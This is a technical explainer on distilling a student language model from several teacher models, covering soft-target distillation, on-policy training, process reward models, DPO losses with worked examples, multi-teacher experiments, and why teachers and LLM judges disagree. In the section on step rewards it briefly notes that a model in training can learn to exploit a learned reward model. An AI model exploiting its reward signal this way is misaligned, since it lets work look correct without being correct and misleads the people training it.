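# Training a Student Model on the Step-Level Disagreements of Several Frontier Teachers

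## What are a teacher, a student, a step and a preference pair?

Knowledge distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually bigger and costs more to run, and developers hope the student will be nearly as good at some set of tasks for a fraction of the price. A student can also have several teachers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell access to frontier models, the most capable ones on the market, and a developer could send the same half-finished task to a model from each company and compare the next steps they propose. When the steps differ, one may well be better than another, and pairing the better step with the worse one gives a training example that no single teacher's solution contains.

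No published system appears to combine several frontier teachers, disagreement as the trigger, and training on single steps. The evidence on whether this combination would work comes from systems with two of these three features. Those systems share a small set of terms, many of them from three papers published between 2015 and 2023.

### Copying the text or matching the probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. A student can therefore learn from the text the teacher wrote, or from all the probabilities the teacher computed at each position.

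Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method and explained why the probabilities are useful. An image classifier given a picture of a BMW assigns only a tiny probability to "garbage truck", but that is still many times the probability it assigns to "carrot", and the ratio carries information about how the model generalizes. To raise such small probabilities, they divided the network's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before converting them to probabilities, $q_i = \exp(z_i/T)/\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)$. A higher $T$ gives a flatter distribution. On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when trained the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match the softened outputs of a large network, which itself made 67. In one variant, they removed every 3 from the data used for distillation. After they corrected a single bias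 term, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" often used a group of models as the teacher. In a speech-recognition experiment, one network was trained on the averaged predictions of ten others. This raised its accuracy from 58.9% to 60.8%, compared with 61.1% for the ten together. Distillation has therefore included learning from several teachers since the term was introduced. But averaging hides disagreement. If five networks are sure of one answer and five are sure of another, the student is trained only on an average split evenly between the two.

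For language models, the loss compares teacher and student at every token position. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, write it (leaving out the temperature) as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_t D\big(q(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the teacher's distribution over the next token, $p_\theta$ is the student's, $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. $D$ is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(q/p_\theta)$ under $q$, which is zero when the two agree. If the developer has only the teacher's text, $q$ becomes 1 on the token the teacher wrote and 0 on every other token, and the loss at that position becomes $-\log p_\theta(x_t)$. Training with this loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which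 teaches a model to reproduce given outputs.

A student gets less information from each example when it has access only to the teacher's text. If a teacher puts 60% on one token and 40% on another, a student with access to the probabilities gets both numbers from one example. A student with only the text sees one of the two tokens, and would need many samples from the same starting point to recover the split. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that sampled text is an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so the target is the same in the long run.

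With outside teachers, meaning models that another organization owns, there is normally no choice. *SODA* (2026), a distillation method built for this situation, describes text-only access as the practical reality for GPT-5 and Claude, and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) puts Gemini 2.5 in the same class. There are partial exceptions. Where a commercial interface does return probabilities, *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) gives the typical limit as the 20 likeliest tokens. Anthropic, in its documentation for calling Claude through OpenAI's software kit, lists the field that requests them as ignored. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers got some probabilities out of GPT-5.1 and its successors with reasoning switched off, and quoted an error message for other GPT-5 models stating that reasoning models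 do not support the feature. Even where the request works, the numbers cover text that the model itself has just written, which is no help to someone who wants a teacher's probabilities for the student's text. (Most commercial providers also forbid customers to train competing models on the output.)

### Off-policy and on-policy data

The easiest way to train the student is to collect a large set of teacher solutions once and fine-tune the student on them. In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here means the model that writes the text. The teacher solutions are therefore off-policy data, because the student did not write them. On-policy data is text that the student writes and a teacher or automatic check then grades.

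Off-policy data rarely contains the student's mistakes, because a good teacher rarely makes them. Nearly every example shows the student how to continue a solution that is correct so far, but in use the student continues its own text. Suppose it makes a mistake on 2% of steps. Over 50 steps, only $0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$ of its attempts contain no mistakes, and the other 64% reach at least one situation that its training data hardly covered. There is no reason to expect the error rate to stay at 2% after that. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes this cascade. Van Duijn and colleagues call its cause by its common name, exposure bias, and warn that it compounds over an agent's long runs. Thinking Machines compares off-policy training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but are played in positions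 a novice will seldom reach.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the remedy on small models. Each student had between 77 million and 800 million parameters and generated its own outputs, and a teacher of about 3 billion parameters supplied its token probabilities for that text. Averaged over student sizes, this improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did on summarization, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on grade-school arithmetic. These models are old and tiny, but *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models whose developers adopted the method.

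A teacher that returns only text cannot grade the student's tokens in this way, but it can read the student's unfinished solution and propose the next step, or compare two candidate steps. This is a coarser form of on-policy feedback, and it is available to someone who relies on outside models.

Laboratories in 2026 mostly distill from teachers they can run themselves. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the classic use of a large model to train a small one, in Google's Gemma 3 and in the compact models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on the written reasoning of its R1. Several laboratories also merge specialist versions of their own model into a single student. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer 2.5 on itself, using the model with a hint in its input as the teacher for the same model without the hint. Merging specialists is spreading fast but is not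 universal. Lambert and Timbers (2026) found no mention of it in the recipe for Kimi K2.5 in their *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*.

### Steps, prefixes and trajectories

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the OpenAI paper that made step-level training data prominent, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues defined a step as one line of a solution, so that people could label steps by hand. They trained a model to write its solutions one step per line. In one of their problems, the goal is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The solution names the numerator $x$, writes the denominator as $3x-7$, sets $x/(3x-7) = 2/5$, gets $5x = 2(3x-7)$, then $5x = 6x-14$, and finally $x = 14$, with each step on its own line.

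*A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) defines a step as a sequence of tokens $a_t$, usually one coherent deduction, though some methods treat a single token or the entire response as the step. The prefix is the model's input when it writes step $t$, consisting of the question and all earlier steps, $s_t = (q, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$. The trajectory is the full sequence from the question to the final answer.

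A step is slightly harder to define for an agent, a model that can use tools such as a web search or a code editor. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a training recipe for agents, counts as a step either a stretch of generated text or a tool call (the tool's name and its arguments). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the reasoning and the tool call that follows it into one step. Two teachers that propose the same edit to a file for different reasons therefore disagree if the step includes the reasoning, but agree if it is only the tool call.

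Whatever a tool returns also becomes part of the prefix, although no model wrote it. In an example from van Duijn and colleagues, a user asks about the weekend weather in Leiden and whether to bring an umbrella. The agent calls a forecast tool for two days, reads that Saturday is rainy and Sunday clear, and answers. If it had requested only Saturday's forecast, every later step would have started from different information. Comparing the fifth steps of two trajectories is therefore mostly meaningless, but it is fair if both steps follow the same prefix.

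### Reward for the answer and reward for the step

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives an example in which an agent has to fix a failing test. After seeing the file's contents, the agent finds an off-by-one error on line 42 and edits the line, and all tests then pass. The rewards for the three steps are 0, 0 and +1. This kind of reward, called outcome reward, is useful because a computer can often check it. But it doesn't indicate which step deserves credit when the tests pass or blame when they fail. It can also reward wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

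The alternative is to score every step. A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to do this. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines it compactly: given a question $q$ and the first $t-1$ steps, the model returns the probability that the next step is correct,

$$p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ now stands for a whole step. An outcome reward model, by contrast, takes the question and the full solution and returns one probability, that the final answer is correct.

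Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. They scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, so one doubtful step lowers the whole score. To test the reward model trained on these labels, they had it pick the best of many solutions to each problem. On questions from recent school-level science and mathematics exams, its picks were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for a majority vote. On a sample of the MATH benchmark, it reached 78.2%. Current models score much higher, but the comparison between the two kinds of reward is still informative. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weakened because the two reward models had different training sets, but a smaller experiment with identical data also favored step-level labels. Uesato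 and colleagues had earlier found little difference in final performance on easier problems.

The idea is harder to apply outside mathematics. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that the correctness of a single action by an agent is often not clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from how the task turns out. It also objects that a PRM is a learned judge, which a model in training can learn to exploit, whereas a passed test is harder to fake.

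### From a preference pair to a loss

It is often easier to compare two steps than to score either one. A preference pair consists of a prefix and two continuations, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. In the fraction problem, the prefix could end at $5x = 2(3x-7)$. The chosen step could then be $5x = 6x-14$, and the rejected step could be $5x = 6x-7$, where the 7 is not multiplied by 2.

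To train on such pairs, one needs an assumption about where preferences come from. The Bradley–Terry model supposes that each continuation $y$ of a prefix $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one continuation depends only on the difference in scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The older way to use this was to fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then run reinforcement learning against it, with a penalty for straying from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate model is unnecessary. Their argument starts from the same objective, which is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between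 $\pi$ and a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives a sum of two terms. The first is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much likelier $\pi^*$ is than $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to write $y$, and the second is $\beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible continuation, which is far too expensive to compute. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both continuations, so it cancels. (It cancels because both follow the same $x$. With two different prefixes it would not, which is a mathematical reason for comparing steps only from a shared starting point.) What remains is easiest to write with the log-ratio $\rho_\theta(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid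 x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, which is positive when the student is likelier than the reference model to write $y$ after $x$. The DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(\rho_\theta(y_w) - \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $x$ is the prompt in the original paper. For step-level training it is the prefix.
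- $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the chosen and the rejected continuation ("w" for winning, "l" for losing).
- $\pi_\theta$ is the student, with adjustable parameters $\theta$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the student as it was before this stage.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function given above, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

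For a pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the student and reference are identical before training, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2 \approx 0.693$. Suppose that after some updates the log-ratio of the chosen step is +2, so the student is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference to write it. The log-ratio of the rejected step is −1, so the student is about 0.37 times as likely to write it. The margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3) \approx 0.554$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same shift would give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of about 0.201, so a smaller $\beta$ leaves more loss to reduce by moving the student further in the same direction.

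The gradient raises the probability of the chosen step and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. In the example, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.43, while pairs that the student still ranks the wrong way round get a weight above 0.5. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −4 would give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss, even though the student would have become less likely to write the chosen step.

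The standard recipe also assumes that the reference model wrote both continuations, which is not true of pairs written by outside teachers. When the model that wrote the pairs is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the chosen continuations and using the resulting model as the reference, which reduces the mismatch.

Distillation with one teacher often follows this pattern, with whole answers instead of steps. In *daDPO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the usual setup, in which the student is fine-tuned on the teacher's answers and then trained by DPO with the teacher's answer as chosen and its own as rejected. In one test, they removed 20% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter chat model and used the intact model as the teacher. The pruned model's win rate on a chat benchmark was 26.8%, against 65.7% for the teacher. Fine-tuning on the teacher's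 answers raised it to 44.0%, and adding the preference pairs raised it to 50.9%. No one had to judge the pairs, because the method assumes that the teacher's answer is better. That assumption can't determine which step to prefer when two teachers propose different ones.

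## Does a student learn more from several teachers than from the best one?

The simplest way to use several teachers is to fine-tune the student on solutions from all of them. If two teachers solve the same problem in different ways, the student learns to imitate both. The fair comparison is with a student trained on the best teacher alone, because a developer with access to several teachers could always use just one.

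Finding the best teacher takes some work. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) paired each of 11 teachers with each of 5 students, and the results varied greatly between pairings. The strongest teacher can even be the worst choice. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts scored between 19.7 and 22.8 on the CL-bench benchmark. Kimi-K3 was the strongest teacher, with a score of 27.0, but its student scored lowest. That student seems to have learned to reason at similar length to Kimi-K3 without performing as well. If developers can't easily predict which teacher will be best, using all of them looks like a sensible hedge.

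### Adding teachers one at a time

Jin, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, tried this with small students on multiple-choice questions about common sense and biomedicine. Each teacher wrote a rationale, meaning an explanation of its answer, for the training questions. The student learned both to pick the right answer and to reproduce the rationales:

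$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \lambda_j\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale},\,j}$$

Here $n$ is the number of teachers and $\lambda_j$ is the weight on teacher $j$. The loss comes from TinyLLM, an earlier method for two teachers. Jin and colleagues varied the number of teachers from one to four and split a total weight of 4 equally among them. The table gives the students' average accuracy in percent.

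| Teachers | 77M student | 248M student | 783M student |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 XL | 40.5 | 53.6 | 62.5 |
| + Llama 2 | 42.6 | 55.3 | 63.6 |
| + BioMistral | 40.6 | 53.1 | 62.5 |
| + Llama 3.1 | 41.5 | 52.8 | 62.5 |

All three students did best with two teachers. Llama 3.1, the last teacher added, was the most accurate of the four, but it made almost no difference to the largest student. Jin and colleagues attribute these results to knowledge conflict, meaning contradictions between the teachers' rationales, which increase as teachers are added.

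The experiment can't fully separate the effects of conflict between teachers from those of bad teaching. The teachers joined in one fixed order, and the third, BioMistral, correctly answered only 23% of the questions in one of the four test sets. Adding each teacher also reduced the weight of the others. The rationales may also have been of little use, since fine-tuning on the correct answers alone gave 43.5%, 53.1% and 63.2%, better than training with four teachers in every case.

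The proposed remedy, knowledge purification, reduces the rationales for each question to one before training. In one version, GPT-4 reads all of them and writes a combined rationale. Students trained on the combined rationales scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower than students trained on the separate ones, averaged over the runs with two, three and four teachers.

Choosing one rationale worked much better. A small router model predicts which teacher suits each question, and the student sees only that teacher's rationale. Jin and colleagues trained the router on a held-out fifth of the questions, using records of which teachers answered correctly. The best router gained 2.0 to 3.2 points on the same measure. With one rationale chosen per question, the largest student improved each time a teacher was added, from 62.5% to 64.4%, 66.8% and finally 67.2%. The best single-teacher result they report for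 that student was 63.8%.

### Averaging the students

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Merge-of-Thought Distillation*, let every teacher teach every problem, but to separate copies of the student. They took 200 competition problems from each of two mathematics datasets, BOBA and S1K. Four open models (QwQ, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1) wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the training data kept one correct solution per teacher. Each round of training then has three parts:

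1. Make four copies of the current student, one for each teacher.
2. Fine-tune each copy for 50 updates on its own teacher's solutions.
3. Average the copies parameter by parameter, $\theta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \theta^{(t,k)}$, and start the next round from the result.

A change to a parameter keeps its full size if all four teachers push the parameter in the same direction by the same amount, but shrinks to a quarter if only one teacher pushes it. Shen and colleagues ran five rounds and tested the students on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school mathematics contest with 30 problems a year. The scores below are percentages averaged over both years.

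| Student and dataset | Before training | Best single teacher | All solutions pooled | Copies averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BOBA | 71.5 | 71.9 | 72.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, S1K | 71.5 | 72.1 | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, BOBA | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, S1K | 74.6 | 76.6 | 76.3 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-30B, BOBA | 75.8 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, S1K | 75.8 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 79.2 |

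Plain pooling did better than the best single teacher for the smallest student but worse for the two larger ones. Averaging the copies beat the best single teacher in all six rows, by one to three points. It also meant the developer didn't have to choose a teacher, which would have been awkward because QwQ was best for the 8B student, Qwen3-235B was best for the 30B student, and the best teacher for the 14B student depended on the dataset.

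These margins are small. Each of the 60 AIME problems is worth 1.7 points, and averaging each score over 16 attempts doesn't add more problems. For every method, Shen and colleagues also reported the checkpoint that scored best on the test. The averaged student had more training too, since its four copies received 250 updates each, while each alternative received 250 in total. More updates probably wouldn't have helped single-teacher training, though, because its scores often peaked early and then fell.

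The method needs nothing from the teachers except text, plus a reference answer for each problem, so it would also work with outside teachers.

### Weighting teachers by how well they fit

Averaging can cancel useful changes as well as quirks. Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, raise this objection and propose COMPACT, which trains a single student and decides, problem by problem, how much each teacher's solution should count. It computes three scores from the student's own reaction to each solution:

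- **Adaptability** ($A_k$) tracks how likely the student is to give the correct final answer as it reads teacher $k$'s solution. Only increases count, and they count most at words such as "therefore".
- **Consensus** ($C_k$) is high when the student's internal representation of the solution resembles its representations of the other teachers' solutions.
- **Difficulty** ($D_k$) is the student's average loss on the teacher's text, which is high when the student would have been unlikely to write it.

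COMPACT standardizes each score across the teachers, combines them, and turns the totals into weights:

$$\text{Score}_k = \beta_1 A_k + \beta_2 C_k - \beta_3 D_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\exp(\text{Score}_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\text{Score}_j/\tau)}$$

The weight $\alpha_k$ multiplies the loss on teacher $k$'s solution, the $\beta$s set the importance of each score, and a small $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the teacher with the highest total score. If four teachers had total scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1, their weights with $\tau = 1$ would be about 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. Another term in the loss penalizes the student if its final answer depends on which teacher's solution it has just read.

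With about 200 mathematics examples from each of four open teachers, COMPACT raised Qwen2.5-7B from 77.2% to 82.7% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 30.3% to 46.4% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Merge-of-Thought reached 81.6% and 37.9%. With the 1.5B student, however, an older multi-teacher method scored 58.1% on MATH500 and COMPACT scored 56.2%. Cui and colleagues trained each rival method in its original setting, and their main comparison doesn't include a student trained on only the best of the four teachers with the same data. The results are therefore better evidence that weighting beats averaging than that several teachers beat one.

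*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) warns that rewarding a good fit, by selecting the reasoning steps a student finds easy, discards the most valuable ones, such as an unusual way of breaking up a problem, because they are unfamiliar. Something similar happened when Cui and colleagues removed the adaptability score. Their 1.5B student then learned from the two weaker general-purpose teachers rather than the two reasoning specialists, and its accuracy outside mathematics fell by 9.7% in relative terms. Removing the difficulty score lowered it by almost as much, 8.6%. A measure of fit therefore seems to need to cover both what the student can absorb and what it gains.

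### Building one solution together

All of these methods treat a teacher's solution as a unit. *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Step-wise Multi-Teacher Decoding* (Yun, Shin and colleagues, 2026) presents CoRD, which lets teachers take over from each other partway through a solution. Three open reasoning models, QwQ-32B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, served as teachers and worked on 817 mathematics problems with known answers.

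1. A prompt makes every teacher write its reasoning under numbered step headings, so that one teacher's step is comparable with another's.
2. Each teacher proposes a next step from the same prefix.
3. A scoring model, here QwQ-32B, reads the prefix with the proposed step added and computes how likely it would be to give the correct answer $A$ at that point. For an answer of $M$ tokens, the score is $p(A \mid \text{prefix}, \text{step})^{1/M}$, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long.
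4. The four best partial solutions survive. Each gets three new proposals, and the best four of those twelve go on to the next round.
5. The student is fine-tuned on the best finished solution.

Yun and colleagues also ran the whole experiment with QwQ in all three roles, using three settings for the randomness of its output. QwQ was the best single teacher, so this is almost exactly the comparison needed to answer the question. The table shows results for a 32B student on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, where it scored 71.6% and 53.8% before training.

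| How the training solutions came about | QwQ alone | Three different teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Best complete solution | 74.2 / 62.7 | 75.0 / 62.1 |
| Built together, step by step | 75.8 / 64.4 | 79.6 / 70.2 |
| Complete solutions merged afterwards by GPT-5 mini | 11.9 / 6.9 | 12.7 / 9.0 |

Having three different teachers made no real difference with complete solutions, but with single steps it added 3.8 and 5.8 points to the 32B student's scores. The 7B and 14B students gained 1 to 3 points. Computing time doesn't explain the advantage. When Yun and colleagues doubled the number of complete solutions to choose from, which took longer than CoRD, the 32B student still reached only 74.6% and 63.8%.

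The scoring model matters at least as much as the mix of teachers. When the weakest of the three teachers did the scoring, the student ended at 68.5% and 53.2%, slightly worse than before training. CoRD also needs the reference answer at every step, so it can't be used without changes on tasks where nobody knows the answer.

CoRD uses several teachers and chooses among their proposals at each step, as a system for training on frontier teachers' step-level disagreements would need to. But its teachers are not frontier models, and it compares their proposals even when they agree. It also discards the losing steps, though a discarded step and a surviving one could serve as a preference pair when they continue the same prefix. Yun and colleagues use only supervised fine-tuning and leave preference training to future work.

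### Frontier teachers and a coding student

*Compete then Collaborate* (Kim, 2026) used three frontier models, Claude, GPT and Grok, as teachers. They solved Python problems, and a program ran their code against hidden tests. When a solution failed, the teacher received the error and had up to two more tries. Only solutions that passed went into the training data. Gemini took part in a ranking of the teachers but supplied no training data. The students were the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. To compare teachers fairly, Kim trained one student per teacher on the 197 problems that all the teachers had solved.

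On 150 test problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, the 7B student solved 76.7% before training. It solved 74.0% after learning from Claude, 70.0% from GPT, 69.3% from Grok and 72.7% from the pooled solutions of all three. The 32B student started at 82.0% and fell to between 77.3% and 80.0%, depending on the teacher. The drop from 76.7% to 72.7% is six problems, which could easily be chance, but all seven fine-tuned students scored lower than before training.

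Kim argues that imitation passes on a style of writing code, which a competent coding model has little to gain from. The main cause of the damage can't be wrong answers, because every solution had passed its tests, or conflict between teachers, because each teacher did damage alone.

Kim then trained the student with reinforcement learning, giving it problems without the solutions. The student wrote its own programs and earned a reward for the share of tests they passed, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. On 68 held-out contest problems, it solved 4 before any training, 2 after imitating the pooled solutions, and 5 at the end of reinforcement learning, after reaching a high of 6 during that stage.

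Sixty-eight problems are far too few to support Kim's claim that this reversal is robust. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 2% to 14% for a score of 4 out of 68, and roughly 3% to 18% for a score of 6. If the student still solved its original four problems and added two, only two results changed, and both changes would be improvements by chance one time in four. The score of 6 is also the highest among several checkpoints, all tested on the same problems.

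Even a large gain would be weak evidence for the value of using several teachers. The contest problems were public and the reinforcement learning used none of the teachers' text, so the teachers contributed at most information about which problems were solvable. Kim reports no run on problems chosen without the teachers' help.

Reinforcement learning can also follow imitation, and then the score after imitation may be misleading. *TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), on a reasoning model for telecommunications, compares fine-tuning on one teacher with fine-tuning on a mixture. Right after fine-tuning, the mixture was behind on both tests (68.0% against 72.0%, and 42.0% against 59.0%). After 100 updates of reinforcement learning, it was ahead on both (75.0% against 65.2%, and 75.0% against 72.9%). The mixture also used different methods of generating solutions for different types of question, so the number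 of teachers wasn't the only difference. Still, a developer who plans to train on preference pairs after imitation shouldn't reject a mixture of teachers based only on its score right after imitation.

### Conflicting content and mismatched style

Teachers conflict in content when they give different answers or contradictory reasons. Such conflicts probably caused much of the harm in the experiment by Jin and colleagues, where two of the four teachers were wrong about half the time. Choosing one teacher per question removes the contradiction. Checking responses against reference answers or with software tests also removes most of it, although teachers sometimes reach a correct answer through bad reasoning.

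Those filters don't catch mismatched style. The DeepSeek-R1 solutions that Shen and colleagues used were all correct, and R1 was a stronger model than their 8B student, yet training on R1's solutions alone lowered the student's score by 7.5 points with one dataset and 5.7 with the other. Yun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini merge solutions from three different teachers. The merged solutions had the right answer 91% of the time, but they condensed long, exploratory reasoning into a short summary, and students trained to imitate them could hardly solve anything.

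In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of style more directly. Training Qwen3-8B on code solutions from GPT-OSS-120B lowered its results on two programming benchmarks by 3.25% and 10.02%. They then had the two models take turns within each solution, with the student writing the stylistic parts and the teacher writing the rest. Training on these joint solutions raised the results by 11.25% and 6.68%.

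A single teacher can cause that problem, and several can make it worse if their styles also clash with each other. In *Falcon-H1R*, Chaabane, Khanna and colleagues (2026) expected a mixture of teachers to help their 7B reasoning model generalize. When they mixed teachers across subjects such as mathematics and code, the student scored lower than with the best single teacher, and its output became less predictable. They suspect that the teachers' reasoning styles conflicted, but they report no experiment that isolates this cause.

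Pooling teachers is most likely to help when they have different strengths and there is a reliable way to choose which to follow for each question, or preferably for each step. It is most likely to hurt when an already competent student has to imitate all of them at once. Checking answers removes much of the conflict in content but does little to reduce differences in style. These differences also matter for preference pairs, because two teachers can propose next steps that look quite different but are equally good.

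## What does it mean when teachers disagree?

Teachers can disagree about the next step even when none of them has made a mistake. The table lists five causes of disagreement and a test for each. Its examples use the fraction problem from the first section, with the prefix ending at $5x = 2(3x-7)$. The exception is the row on ambiguity, which uses the weather question and supposes that the user asks about "the weekend" on a Sunday.

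| Cause | One teacher's step | Another teacher's step | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher is wrong | $5x = 6x-14$ | $5x = 6x-7$ | Check the step or the answer it leads to |
| Both steps are valid | $5x = 6x-14$ | $\tfrac{5}{2}x = 3x-7$ | Score each step separately, or work out all the good steps |
| Only the wording differs | $5x = 6x-14$ | Expanding the bracket gives $5x = 6x-14$ | Compare the equations or tool calls instead of the text |
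| The task is ambiguous | Get today's forecast | Get next weekend's forecast | Make the instructions clearer and ask again |
| Sampling was random | $5x = 6x-14$ | $\tfrac{5}{2}x = 3x-7$, but the reverse on the next call | Ask the same teacher several times |

A preference pair needs one step that is better than the other, as when teachers disagree because one made a mistake. Two valid steps may also differ in quality. But if the teachers differ only in wording, the pair teaches the student a style. If they differ because the task is ambiguous, it teaches one reading of the task, and if they differ by chance, it teaches nothing. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), on disagreement between annotators, separates systematic from random variation because a model can learn only from the systematic part.

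### Asking the same teacher again

A teacher normally samples its tokens at random, so a second call can produce a different step or verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict on the question. If that rate held for every question, two calls to the same judge would disagree on $2 \times 0.136 \times 0.864 \approx 23\%$ of questions. A developer who calls each of two teachers once could easily mistake this randomness for a difference between the teachers.

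The flip rate averaged 23.6% on 15 questions and 2.9% on the other 14. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model pick its most likely token, reduced the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Some of these flips may be due to answer order rather than chance, because Yagubyan shuffled the two answers between calls. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the effect of order at temperature zero. For the median judge, swapping the answers changed 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, and 17% on JudgeBench, whose items have objectively correct answers. Repeated calls should therefore also swap the order.

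Repetition can't reveal a mistake that a teacher makes every time. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge (0.992 out of 1) and also the most biased towards a particular position. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports the same pattern in essay scoring, where each model's scores were consistent but wrong in a direction specific to that model. Repetition also doesn't settle every disagreement. After 50 calls each, Yagubyan's two judges still had different majority verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions, though in three of them one judge had called a tie.

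### Disagreements that survive repetition

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this comparison into a number. They sample several answers from each model and compute how similar the answers are in meaning. Call the average similarity among one model's own answers $S_{\text{self}}$, and the average similarity between its answers and those of a panel of models $S_{\text{cross}}$. The score is

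$$\text{EU} = (1 - S_{\text{cross}}) - (1 - S_{\text{self}}) = S_{\text{self}} - S_{\text{cross}}$$

EU stands for epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether this is the right model to trust. If a teacher's answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.5 to the panel's, the score is 0.4. If their similarity to each other were also 0.5, the score would be 0, because the teacher would disagree with the panel no more than with itself. The method needs only text, so it works with outside teachers.

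In the main tests, on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this score was useful where self-checks fail. Among the 5% of cases in which a model was most consistent with itself, wrong answers had a clearly higher score than right ones. In another test, on short factual questions, a wrong answer got a higher uncertainty score than a right one 59% of the time for GPT-4o and 53% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where chance is 50%. Adding the comparison with other models raised these figures to 70% and 58%.

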